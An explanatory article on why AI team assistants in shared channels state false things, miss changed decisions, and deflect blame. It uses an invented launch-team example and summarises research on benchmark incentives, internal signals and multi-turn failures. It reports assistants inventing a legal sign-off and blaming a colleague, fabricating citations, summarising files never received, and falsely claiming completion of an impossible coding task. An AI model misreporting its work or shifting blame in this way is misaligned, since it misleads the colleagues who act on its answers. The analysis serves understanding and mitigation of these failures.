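# Hallucination, Lost Context and Deflected Responsibility in AI Team Assistants

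## What is a team assistant, and how does it fail?

A team assistant is a language model that several people address in the same chat, channel or meeting. It answers questions about the team's work, writes summaries and reminders, takes notes, and in some products drafts documents or changes code. The workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams both host such assistants. The main difference from an ordinary chatbot is that when one person asks a question, everyone in the channel can read the answer, and some will act on it without having followed the discussion it came from.

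Three kinds of failure recur in team assistants. An assistant may state things that are false, overlook changes made during the conversation, or respond to a correction by denying the error or blaming somebody else. These failures also occur in one-to-one chats. All three depend partly on what text the model was given, so we explain the mechanics first.

### How a channel becomes a reply

A language model takes in text and computes, for each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probability that it comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The model can take into account a decision the team made last Tuesday only if the text includes it, because the general patterns the model learned in training contain nothing about that decision.

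The harness is the software that puts the text together. For each reply, it produces one long stream: system instructions from the maker and the customer, then the conversation's messages with labels for who wrote them, then any files, search results or stored notes that seem relevant. The people in the chat see only part of this. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive illustration for users of its coding tool Claude Code, shows the stream beginning with about 4,200 tokens of core instructions that the user never sees. The labels matter more in a team than in a private chat. A single "user" label is enough for one person, but when four people share a channel, the harness also has to add their names. If it omits or confuses the names, the model can only guess who wrote each message from its wording.

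The stream can be no longer than the context window, which is the most text a model can read when it writes one reply. In the Claude Code illustration, that limit is 200,000 tokens. That is a lot of chat, but a busy channel with attached documents can exceed it, and longer inputs cost more to process, so harnesses shorten the input. OpenClaw, an open-source harness, does this in two ways. "Compaction" replaces older history with a summary and keeps recent messages intact, while "pruning" removes old tool results from the model's input but leaves the full transcript on disk. A person can therefore have access to the complete record of a conversation while the model receives only a shortened version.

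A model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, and answering a question does not change it. A conversation seems continuous because the harness sends the model the earlier messages again each time. If the harness stops sending them, the model no longer has access to the conversation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, without the history of earlier sessions, though stored notes or standing instructions can supply some of the missing information.

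There are two common ways to fill it. Retrieval searches stored text for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the input, usually in their original wording. A memory system extracts facts from past conversation, rewrites them and stores them for later retrieval. A stored memory is therefore a new statement that software wrote at a particular moment, and it can be wrong or go out of date independently of the messages behind it.

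### What current products read, post and store

OpenAI began piloting group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025. Up to twenty people could join a shared conversation through a link. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a model that followed the conversation and decided when to reply, though anyone could call on it by name. It did not use members' personal ChatGPT memories or create new ones from the group chat. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to start or join a group chat since 9 July 2026. Existing chats remain readable, and members outside the UK can keep posting for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on.

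OpenAI has since brought assistants into the apps where teams already talk. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* covers an assistant that answers when someone mentions it in a channel where the organisation has enabled it. Customers can also build their own agents for Slack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists what such an agent can draw on: its instructions, attached files, connected apps, the Slack channel's context and, if the customer has switched it on, memory. According to OpenAI's setup instructions, whoever sets up the agent decides whether it responds to all relevant messages or only to mentions. In September 2026 the company added ChatGPT Space, which *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) reported alongside the arrival of ChatGPT in Slack and Teams.

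Microsoft's Facilitator works mainly in Teams meetings. One participant with the right licence switches it on, and it then takes notes during the meeting and answers in the meeting chat when someone mentions it. Everyone in the meeting except external participants can see the notes and updates. The notes are in a Loop page, a shared document that Microsoft says any participant can edit before, during or after the meeting. A team can therefore correct a wrong note by hand, which most chat products don't allow with a wrong reply.

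The fine print from the 2025 preview of Microsoft's Facilitator shows several ways that meeting notes can omit or misattribute information. The notes drew on the transcript alone, so they would have missed a decision that someone typed into the meeting chat. Without voice recognition, the software attributed remarks by people sitting together in a conference room to the room. Microsoft also acknowledged that its agents treated the first word of a display name as the person's first name, which is wrong for anyone listed surname first. The notes named a participant, not Facilitator, as their author, so that person could appear responsible for the software's mistakes.

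The same preview introduced Channel Agent, an assistant that belongs to one Teams channel and takes that channel's name and icon. It answers questions when mentioned, manages tasks and drafts status reports. A team can appoint people to review the reports before the agent shares them. Its information about a meeting comes from the transcript.

By December 2026, Facilitator could also take notes from a phone and in Teams Rooms, Microsoft's conference-room systems. Microsoft (2026) announced in the same update that people can get an AI-generated recap without saving a transcript. This is good for privacy, but unless someone recorded the meeting, later readers can't check the recap against what was said. Microsoft has delayed another function until February 2027. When a participant asks a factual question and nobody responds, Facilitator will search the web and post an answer unprompted. Microsoft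 (2026) expects this to happen less than once per meeting.

Anthropic's Claude Tag arrived in Slack in June 2026. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) stresses that each channel has one Claude that interacts with everyone, so one person can pick up where another left off. The earlier Claude app for Slack started a new session for every request and had no memory, according to Anthropic's comparison of the two.

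In Claude Tag, each thread (a chain of replies under one Slack message) has its own session. The session can read its thread and the channel's history and can search the wider workspace, but threads do not share state directly. The session posts results in the thread, where anyone in the channel can see them and redirect the work. Anthropic keeps a transcript of every session, and deleting a message in Slack does not remove it from the transcript.

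Claude Tag can also post without being mentioned. Until August 2026, a small classifier decided when it should, judging each new message on its own. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes two engineers, one with a theory about a bug and the other with the evidence for it. Neither engineer's message asks for anything, so a filter that sees one message at a time ignores both. The model itself now decides, using the channel's messages, its stored notes and any standing instructions. Anthropic reports an improvement of roughly 30% but did not publish the test behind that figure. Claude is still designed to stop reading a channel's top level after about 100 top-level messages without a post of its own, until someone mentions it.

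Claude Tag's memory consists of short notes on each channel, such as who owns what and which decisions were made, and workspace notes that it reads in every channel. In the summer of 2026, a decision from one public channel was available in all the others. By October, decisions stayed in their own channel, and the workspace notes were for wider conventions. Anthropic describes memory as "a curated note, not a transcript" and warns that entries a few weeks old can describe an owner or a convention that no longer exists. Anyone in the channel can list and correct the notes, but someone has to think to do it.

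### The launch date

The later discussion uses a simple invented case. Four people share a channel for a product launch. Maya runs the project, Tom writes the software, Aisha does the marketing and Luis handles customer support. Maya opens a thread by setting the launch for 3 June. For two weeks the thread is mostly about prices and screenshots, until Tom reports that the payment tests will overrun. Maya replies that the launch moves to 10 June, and Tom and Aisha agree.

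Some days later Luis tags the assistant and asks for the launch date and anything still outstanding. The assistant answers that the launch is on 3 June and that legal has signed off. Nobody has mentioned legal in the channel, and the lawyers have not looked at the product. Aisha writes that the date is wrong. The assistant apologises and adds that 3 June was the date she had given it.

The legal sign-off is a hallucination, meaning a statement presented as fact that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. Under this definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination. If the lawyers had approved the launch by email that morning without telling anyone in the channel, the assistant's sentence would have been true, but Luis would still have been relying on a lucky guess, because nothing in the assistant's input supported it.

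The wrong date is a failure of context tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date account of what was said, who said it, and what still holds. The date, 3 June, is a superseded fact, something the team did agree on and later replaced. I would treat this failure separately from hallucination because the two need different checks, although the date also fits the wording of the definition of hallucination, since it is now false. The sign-off has no source, but the date came from a message by the project lead, so a checker that only looks for a supporting passage would accept it.

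The model may not be at fault for the wrong date. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, when someone mentioned Claude partway through a thread, it received at most the first 50 messages. If Maya moved the launch in the sixtieth message and Luis tagged the assistant in the seventieth, the input contained the old date, 3 June, but not the new one, 10 June. Unless the model found the change by searching the channel, it would have given the wrong date even if it had read its input perfectly. By October Anthropic had dropped the number, promising only "a window of the thread's messages" and advising users to restate anything critical in long threads. The harness also filters out other bots' replies, so the window would omit a date change announced by a scheduling bot.

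If Maya had edited her opening message instead of posting a new one, her colleagues would see 10 June at the top of the thread and no trace of 3 June. In July, such an edit did not update the text Claude had already received. By October, Claude received a note with the old and new wording, but still no notice when someone deleted a reply. The team and Claude can therefore be working from different versions of the same thread, and an answer that looks invented to the team may accurately report a message they can no longer see. A stale memory note would also produce the answer "3 June", so Luis cannot tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

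The assistant's reply to Aisha is a case of deflected responsibility, which means denying its own error, attributing it to someone else, or apologising without correcting it. These verbs describe the text of the reply and do not imply a motive. If the assistant had apologised to Aisha and then posted 3 June again the next morning, that would also count.

In a private chat, the "you" in "you gave me that date" can refer to only one person. In the channel, the statement is false if "you" means Aisha, who never proposed a date, and half true if it means Maya, who proposed 3 June and then withdrew it. To tell these cases apart, the assistant needs speaker attribution, which means matching each statement to the person or model that made it. An assistant that loses track of who said what can blame the wrong colleague in front of the others.

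Errors in any of the three failures can also be classified by what they misreport. An error about the conversation misreports what people said or agreed, and an error about the world misreports anything else. The claim about Aisha is only an error about the conversation, and the thread alone refutes it. The legal sign-off is an error about the world, which a call to the lawyers would expose. If the assistant had added that Tom reported the sign-off, it would have made both kinds of error in one sentence.

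The launch date is a less obvious case, because it is whatever the team agrees, so no outside source can correct a mistake about it. A web search of the sort Microsoft plans for Facilitator might catch a wrong exchange rate or a misremembered regulation, but it can't show whether the launch is on 3 or 10 June. Luis could check that only by reading the thread or asking someone who had followed it, and he asked for a reminder because he had not been following it.

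## Why does an assistant state things that are false?

When the assistant told Luis that legal had signed off, it wrote a kind of sentence common in launch updates. Predicting the next token does not require such a sentence to have a source. It is harder to explain why developers, who want their models to be accurate, have not trained this habit away. The best-known explanation is by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning from text makes some false statements unavoidable at first, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. *Nature* published a version the following April, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which added experiments on four leading models.

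### Errors that come from learning text

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The result is called a base model. It will reproduce some of the false statements in that text, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if every sentence were true.

Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false. Any language model can sort this pile: a program looks up the probability that the model gives each statement and accepts those above a cut-off. The cut-off is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

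error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to make this difference small.

The factor of two comes from the true statements that the sorter wrongly rejects. Only half the pile is true, so these statements make up twice as large a share of real text as of the pile. A well-fitted model has to give low-probability statements a combined probability that roughly matches their share of real text. There are too few true ones to account for that total at such low probabilities, so most of it goes to false ones.

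If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off, so the sorter rejects them all. It is wrong about the true half of the pile, which gives a misclassification rate of 0.5. No date exceeds the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

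Models make fewer mistakes in spelling and grammar because these follow patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model's accuracy depends on how often each one appears in the training text. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because the training text mentions it many times.

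This is only a lower limit, and some hallucinations have other causes. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models also miscount the letters in a word because they process tokens rather than letters.

A question about a team's own affairs, such as whether Maya's lawyers have approved the launch, puts the model in much the same position as the unmentioned birthday does, unless the harness supplies the answer.

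### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers train base models further before people use them in Slack, which reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues link the hallucination that remains to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale, but its instructions could still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

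Two models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its newer GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. But o4-mini also answered 76.8% wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it answered nearly every question and overtook o4-mini on accuracy, but its error rate rose to 76.7%.

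Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

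p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 preprint). A model with confidence 0.6 has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it does better to abstain. If *t* drops to 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the expected score rises to 0.2, so the model should answer. With no penalty, the expected score is 0.6, and even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

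An equivalent version of the rule, which suits a team channel well, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. Suppose that when the assistant says it doesn't know, a colleague gives Luis the right answer three times out of four. If the wait matters little to him, *t* is about 0.75, so the assistant should abstain when its confidence is 0.6. In a private chat no colleague can answer instead, so the same model could reasonably answer more often.

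Kalai and colleagues tried a simple check on four models to see how scoring affects the choice of methods. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that the answers disagreed. The check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, although its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the questions included the scoring rule, a version of the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. Stating the rule alone did not make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than never answering.

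### How much do the incentives explain?

The experiment shows that one way of reducing errors also lowers accuracy scores, but not that developers reject such methods for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower accuracy on SimpleQA than o4-mini and abstained far more, which is some evidence against a strong version of that claim.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked more directly for the effect of incentives. The study put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to openly available models at different stages of training. Post-training, the stage after pretraining, raised the overall rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. The effect of asking for citations on fabrication was 47.8 percentage points greater in the post-trained versions than in the base models. A request for a longer answer of similar length did not account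 for this difference.

These results would be expected if training rewarded answers that look well sourced. However, before collecting any data, the study also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, and this did not happen. Another possible explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model told to cite sources will produce citations whether or not it has any sources. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, because the study never changed the reward during training.

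Models can also state false things when they have the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Across eight set-ups using models from four companies, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. Many of these errors came from models that got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately. Their explanation is that a strong association from training outweighs the detail that matters in the question. For example, many models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away because short distances are associated with walking, even though the car has to get there too.

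The theorem that accompanies these tests is less persuasive. It assumes that once the question has named two candidates, the rest of the wording does not change the balance between them, which nearly guarantees that the more frequent association wins. The test results do not depend on the theorem. They are evidence against the common simplification that a model hallucinates because it doesn't know the answer, but they are consistent with the work of Kalai and colleagues, who never claimed that all errors come from missing facts. If legal approval usually accompanies a launch in the training text, that association could produce the sentence Luis read even if someone had written in the thread that the lawyers hadn't started.

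Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable people find these models, describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would not be much use as a general assistant. The two sides seem to differ over whether to count every failure to give the correct answer, including "I don't know", or only false answers. The second standard is more useful for a team assistant, because Luis would rather hear that the assistant has no information about legal than get an invented approval.

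Users may not want an assistant to admit ignorance too often. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, thinks users could soon give up on ChatGPT if it did so 30% of the time. Xing also expects the proposed changes to raise costs. These objections concern whether companies will adopt the changes, and they don't dispute that benchmarks reward guessing. If anything, they suggest that companies also have a commercial incentive to let models guess. People's preferences may also affect training, since human raters tend to favour replies that agree with them. This tendency matters more when a user disputes an answer.

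### What happens inside the model

To abstain at the right moments, a model's internal activity has to distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't. Interpretability researchers, who study that activity, have found signals that do this, as well as ways those signals fail to stop the model from answering.

In Anthropic's study, a Claude model declined to answer unfamiliar questions by default. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, groups of components that respond to known names can override this default, sometimes wrongly. A blog review of the study by ht0324, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the particular fact requested. A team assistant could plausibly fail in the same way when asked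 for a detail that nobody has written down about a colleague or project the thread mentions constantly.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the decision to answer or abstain in ten smaller open models, just before the first token of the reply. They took the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

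When a question had no answer or the input lacked the necessary information, models still scored answering above abstaining 27% of the time on average, with a range of 11% to 41% across models. A small set of components, typically about 5%, had the most influence on this decision. Those that promoted answering acted in the earlier layers of the network, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Even multiplying the output of the abstaining components by 1,000 barely reduced the number of false answers.

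Nguyen and colleagues conclude from this pattern that hallucination is a failure of control and not of knowledge, which goes a little far. In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. That is well above chance, but a weak signal could still cause some of the errors. The better evidence for a control failure is that a small program trained on the activity of the selected components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on the margin. Some information about whether the question is answerable is evidently lost before it reaches the output.

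In the Claude study, refusal comes first and recognition of a name removes it, while in the smaller models the push towards answering comes first and the correction arrives late. The studies used different models and methods, so the mechanism may differ between models. A product maker with access to a model's internals could perhaps use such signals to hold back doubtful answers, but a team that buys its assistant from a vendor normally sees only the reply.

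### Files that never arrived and words nobody said

Suppose someone posts a contract in the channel and asks for a summary. The file may be a scanned image without readable text, the harness may cut it off at a length limit, or a link may lead to a login page. If the harness does not report the problem, the model receives the request and a filename but little or none of the contract's text. It can still write a convincing summary because it has learned what contracts usually contain.

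OpenAI tested an extreme version of this by asking models about images that the testers had removed. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that names Claude as its writer, reports that OpenAI's o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Such a large drop between two models suggests that this behaviour is not a fixed property of the technology, although the comparison does not show which change in training or design caused it.

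Progress on missing images may not carry over to other impossible requests. The same essay mentions an outside test in which the later GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. The image test also doesn't cover documents that arrive incomplete. A model that receives only the first half of a contract has real text to work from, and its summary of that half may be accurate.

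An invented summary of this kind misstates the contract and falsely implies that the assistant read it. It is hard to catch because the people most likely to rely on it asked for a summary so that they wouldn't have to open the file. In a shared channel, some colleagues may never have had the file at all. Hetzscholdt suggests that systems should report what they read. Even a line giving the number of pages received would show the team that something had gone wrong.

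Even with the right material, an assistant may give an unsupported answer. Naboulsi cites an earlier study that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before they answer. The search may return the wrong case, or the model may misstate the right one.

Errors can also enter meeting notes when software turns speech into text. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper fabricated content in transcripts of medical conversations. Even an accurate summary of such a transcript can repeat the fabricated content. If the transcript of the launch team's call included a sentence about legal approval that nobody spoke, the notes would match the transcript, and only a recording or someone's memory of the call could show the mistake.

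The summarising model can also introduce the error. Tom might say that he will ask legal next week, and the notes might record that legal has approved. The transcript would be correct, so a team that kept it could find the error. With one of Microsoft's transcript-free recaps, the team could not tell whether the error came from the transcription or the summary.

### What the published error rates count

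A model's hallucination rate depends on which questions a benchmark asks and which total it divides the errors by. The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues collected in February 2026 show how much the choice of total matters. The table gives each model's results as shares of all questions, under ordinary prompting without the consistency check. The wrong and unanswered shares are calculated from the published accuracy and one-point-penalty scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

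| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to a similar share of the questions, but Gemini got far more right and Claude abstained far more often. Of the questions each model did not answer correctly, Gemini gave a wrong answer to more than nine-tenths and Claude to about half. The share of wrong answers among all questions measures how often a team will meet a false answer, while the share among questions not answered correctly shows what the model does when it lacks the right one.

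The AA-Omniscience benchmark, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts in the second way. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a hallucination rate of 86% on it and an accuracy of 57%, the highest at the time. The 86% covers only the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. The hallucination rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were 50% and 36%. GPT-5.5 combined this high accuracy with a strong tendency to answer when it should have abstained, as accuracy-based grading would favour. Companies have since replaced all the models in these comparisons, and the figures are weak evidence of how their successors behave.

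Both benchmarks consist of isolated factual questions. A team assistant also searches, uses tools and works through several steps, and each step is another chance for error. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked whole runs of this kind on questions of Chinese law for 27 types of error, including invented statutes, misread search results and forgotten or misremembered earlier turns. Between 89% and 99% of runs contained at least one error, depending on the model and the harness.

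Those numbers are high partly because the benchmark counts a run even if it contains only one error. Among questions with a fixed answer, it also kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts. A team choosing a product can learn more from the comparison between harnesses. With the same model, GPT-5.4, process errors such as faulty reasoning steps or misused search results appeared in 46% of runs under one harness and 67% under another.

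## Why does an assistant lose track when a conversation changes?

The assistant may have told Luis that the launch was on 3 June because Maya's later message was missing from its input, but models also make this kind of mistake when the input contains the whole conversation. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with one simulated user and one model. These experiments let researchers compare a model's results on the same task with and without a change of plan, but they can't show how often the mistake happens in a real channel.

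### One request in several pieces

People often reveal what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this hurts language models' performance. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. The tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents.

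In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting follow in separate messages. A second language model played the user, picking the piece that best fitted the conversation so far and rewording it. The conversation ended when the tested model gave the right answer or the pieces ran out.

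When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, models scored 95% as well as they did on the original instruction, so splitting it had lost little information. When the same pieces arrived one at a time, performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest, dropped from 98% to 36% on tool calls. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are out of date, but later studies have reused the method and many of the tasks.

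Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, because a model can answer the same messages differently each time. They call the 90th percentile of the ten scores the model's aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The researchers concluded that the models could mostly still do the tasks but no longer did them dependably.

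The definition of aptitude is generous, though. In four of the six tasks, an answer scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that solves one of these problems in only two runs out of ten gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 for it. The small fall in aptitude therefore means that good runs still occur, but they may be rare. The average score is a better guide to what a team can expect when it asks its question once.

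In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made results much less reliable, and splitting it further made little difference. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, did not help much. Even at zero, the gap between good and bad runs was around 30 points, because one different word early on can change the rest of a conversation. Translation was an exception. Neither model did noticeably worse when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, presumably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones.

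### How an early guess persists

Suppose the user has mentioned the rate of 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60, but not that eight melt every hour. A model that answers at this point will say three hours, when the right answer is five. When the user brings up the melting, the model's input still contains its own "three hours" and the working behind it. The model has to discard part of that working, but it often patches the old answer instead.

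Laban and colleagues found several signs of this. In the maths and programming tasks, conversations averaged a score of 31 when the model first gave a full answer in the opening fifth, and 64 when it first did so in the final fifth. The researchers did not control when the models answered, so the conversations with late answers may have been easier in other ways. The length of the answers is more direct evidence. Correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from a single message, which suggests that they still contained code for things the user had never asked for.

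Models also scored lower on five of the six tasks when their replies were longer. Laban and colleagues think this is because a long reply contains more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. The two reasoning models in the study, which write out their working before they reply, did no better than the others, and their replies were a third longer. Asking a question would often have been safer than guessing, but models seldom ask. The paper cites an analysis of chat logs in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask a follow-up question.

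The position of a message also matters. In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents at every turn and the model cited its sources, so the researchers could count how often it used each turn. By the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest turn, and only 8% each to those from the second and third. Earlier research had found that models similarly neglect the middle of long documents. The stronger models showed this neglect less. In a long thread, a model is most likely to miss a decision that the team made halfway through.

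### Requests that change along the way

The simulated users in that experiment only added information, whereas Maya replaced one date with another. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) studied three kinds of change: the user adds a detail, corrects a detail, or moves on to a related task, such as booking a table after finding a restaurant.

Each conversation was built backwards from an existing test question. The last message always completes the original question, so the test's usual answer key still works. The earlier messages contain invented details and tasks that the user later replaces. In the main test, each kind of change happened twice. The table covers five of the nine models and shows the percentage of tasks each got right, first from a single message and then after six changes.

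| Model | Maths | Database queries | Document search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The zero for GPT-5.1 partly reflects the harness's limit of 100 tool calls per message, which the model used up looking through the code. Tack and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 twice as many calls because those models hit the limit more readily, and DeepSeek then lost nothing on software repair. There were also only 50 repair tasks, so each one is worth two percentage points.

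Switching tasks usually lowered scores the most. On the maths problems, GPT-5.5 scored 96% after two added details, 97% after two corrections and 87.5% after two switches. Its database scores followed the same pattern, at 76%, 77% and 65%. In document search, however, added details cut GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%, while switches lowered it by only three points.

GPT-5.1's accuracy depended more on the number of changes in a conversation than on the number of messages. It got 87% of the maths problems right in four-message conversations with one change of each kind. In seven-message conversations, it got 87.5% right when the three extra messages repeated earlier ones, and 82% when they made three more changes.

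Recent models therefore handle a plain correction like Maya's fairly well in a short conversation. But her thread also moved between prices, screenshots and payment tests. Tack and colleagues found that models did worse when further changes followed a switch, because they had to combine what still held from before the switch with what had changed since.

### Suggestions that nobody adopted

People also suggest changes that the team doesn't adopt. Aisha might ask whether 17 June would be better for the press, and Maya might say no. The launch date has not changed, but the thread now contains another date. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested cases like this on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

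One of the 414 tasks asks what a chef spent on four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. The answer is $300. In one version of the conversation, the user suggests changing the order to two bags and then drops the idea, so the answer is still $300. In another, the user goes ahead with the change, and the answer becomes $150. A third version has two questions about the number of bags but no suggestion to change it.

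On average, models got 91.7% of the tasks right from a single message and 55.4% when the information came in pieces. Adding the two clarifying questions lowered the second figure to 51.0%. A suggested change lowered it to 49.9% when the user accepted it and to 47.4% when the user rejected it. Among four of the models, accuracy was 21 points lower after four separate rejected suggestions than with none, and 8 points lower after four rounds of clarifying questions.

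The wrong answers often included content that the user had rejected or replaced. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 a task and Jenny $0.50, and each does 20 tasks. The user suggested raising Jairus's pay to $0.90 and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and gave the difference as $8 instead of $6. When a model solved a problem without the interruption but missed it after a rejected suggestion, its answer included the rejected content about 60% of the time. After an accepted change, 31% of such errors included the old content. These figures count any mention, even in a code comment, so the rejected or old content did not cause the error in every case.

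Mentioning a change lowered accuracy even within a single message. When the researchers put the full task, the suggestion and the decision into one message, accuracy was 7.5 points lower for rejected changes and 5.7 points lower for accepted ones than when the message stated only what was wanted. Chen and colleagues describe this as treating what someone mentioned as if it were in effect.

The larger drop, from 91.7% to 55.4%, needs more caution. Five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% on the split database tasks, which is odd for models of such different ability, so something in the test may have capped their scores. Chen and colleagues also did not report the bulleted-list control that Laban and colleagues used to check for lost information. The comparisons between accepted, rejected and merely discussed changes are safer because they all start from the same split tasks.

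### Is the model guessing or misunderstanding?

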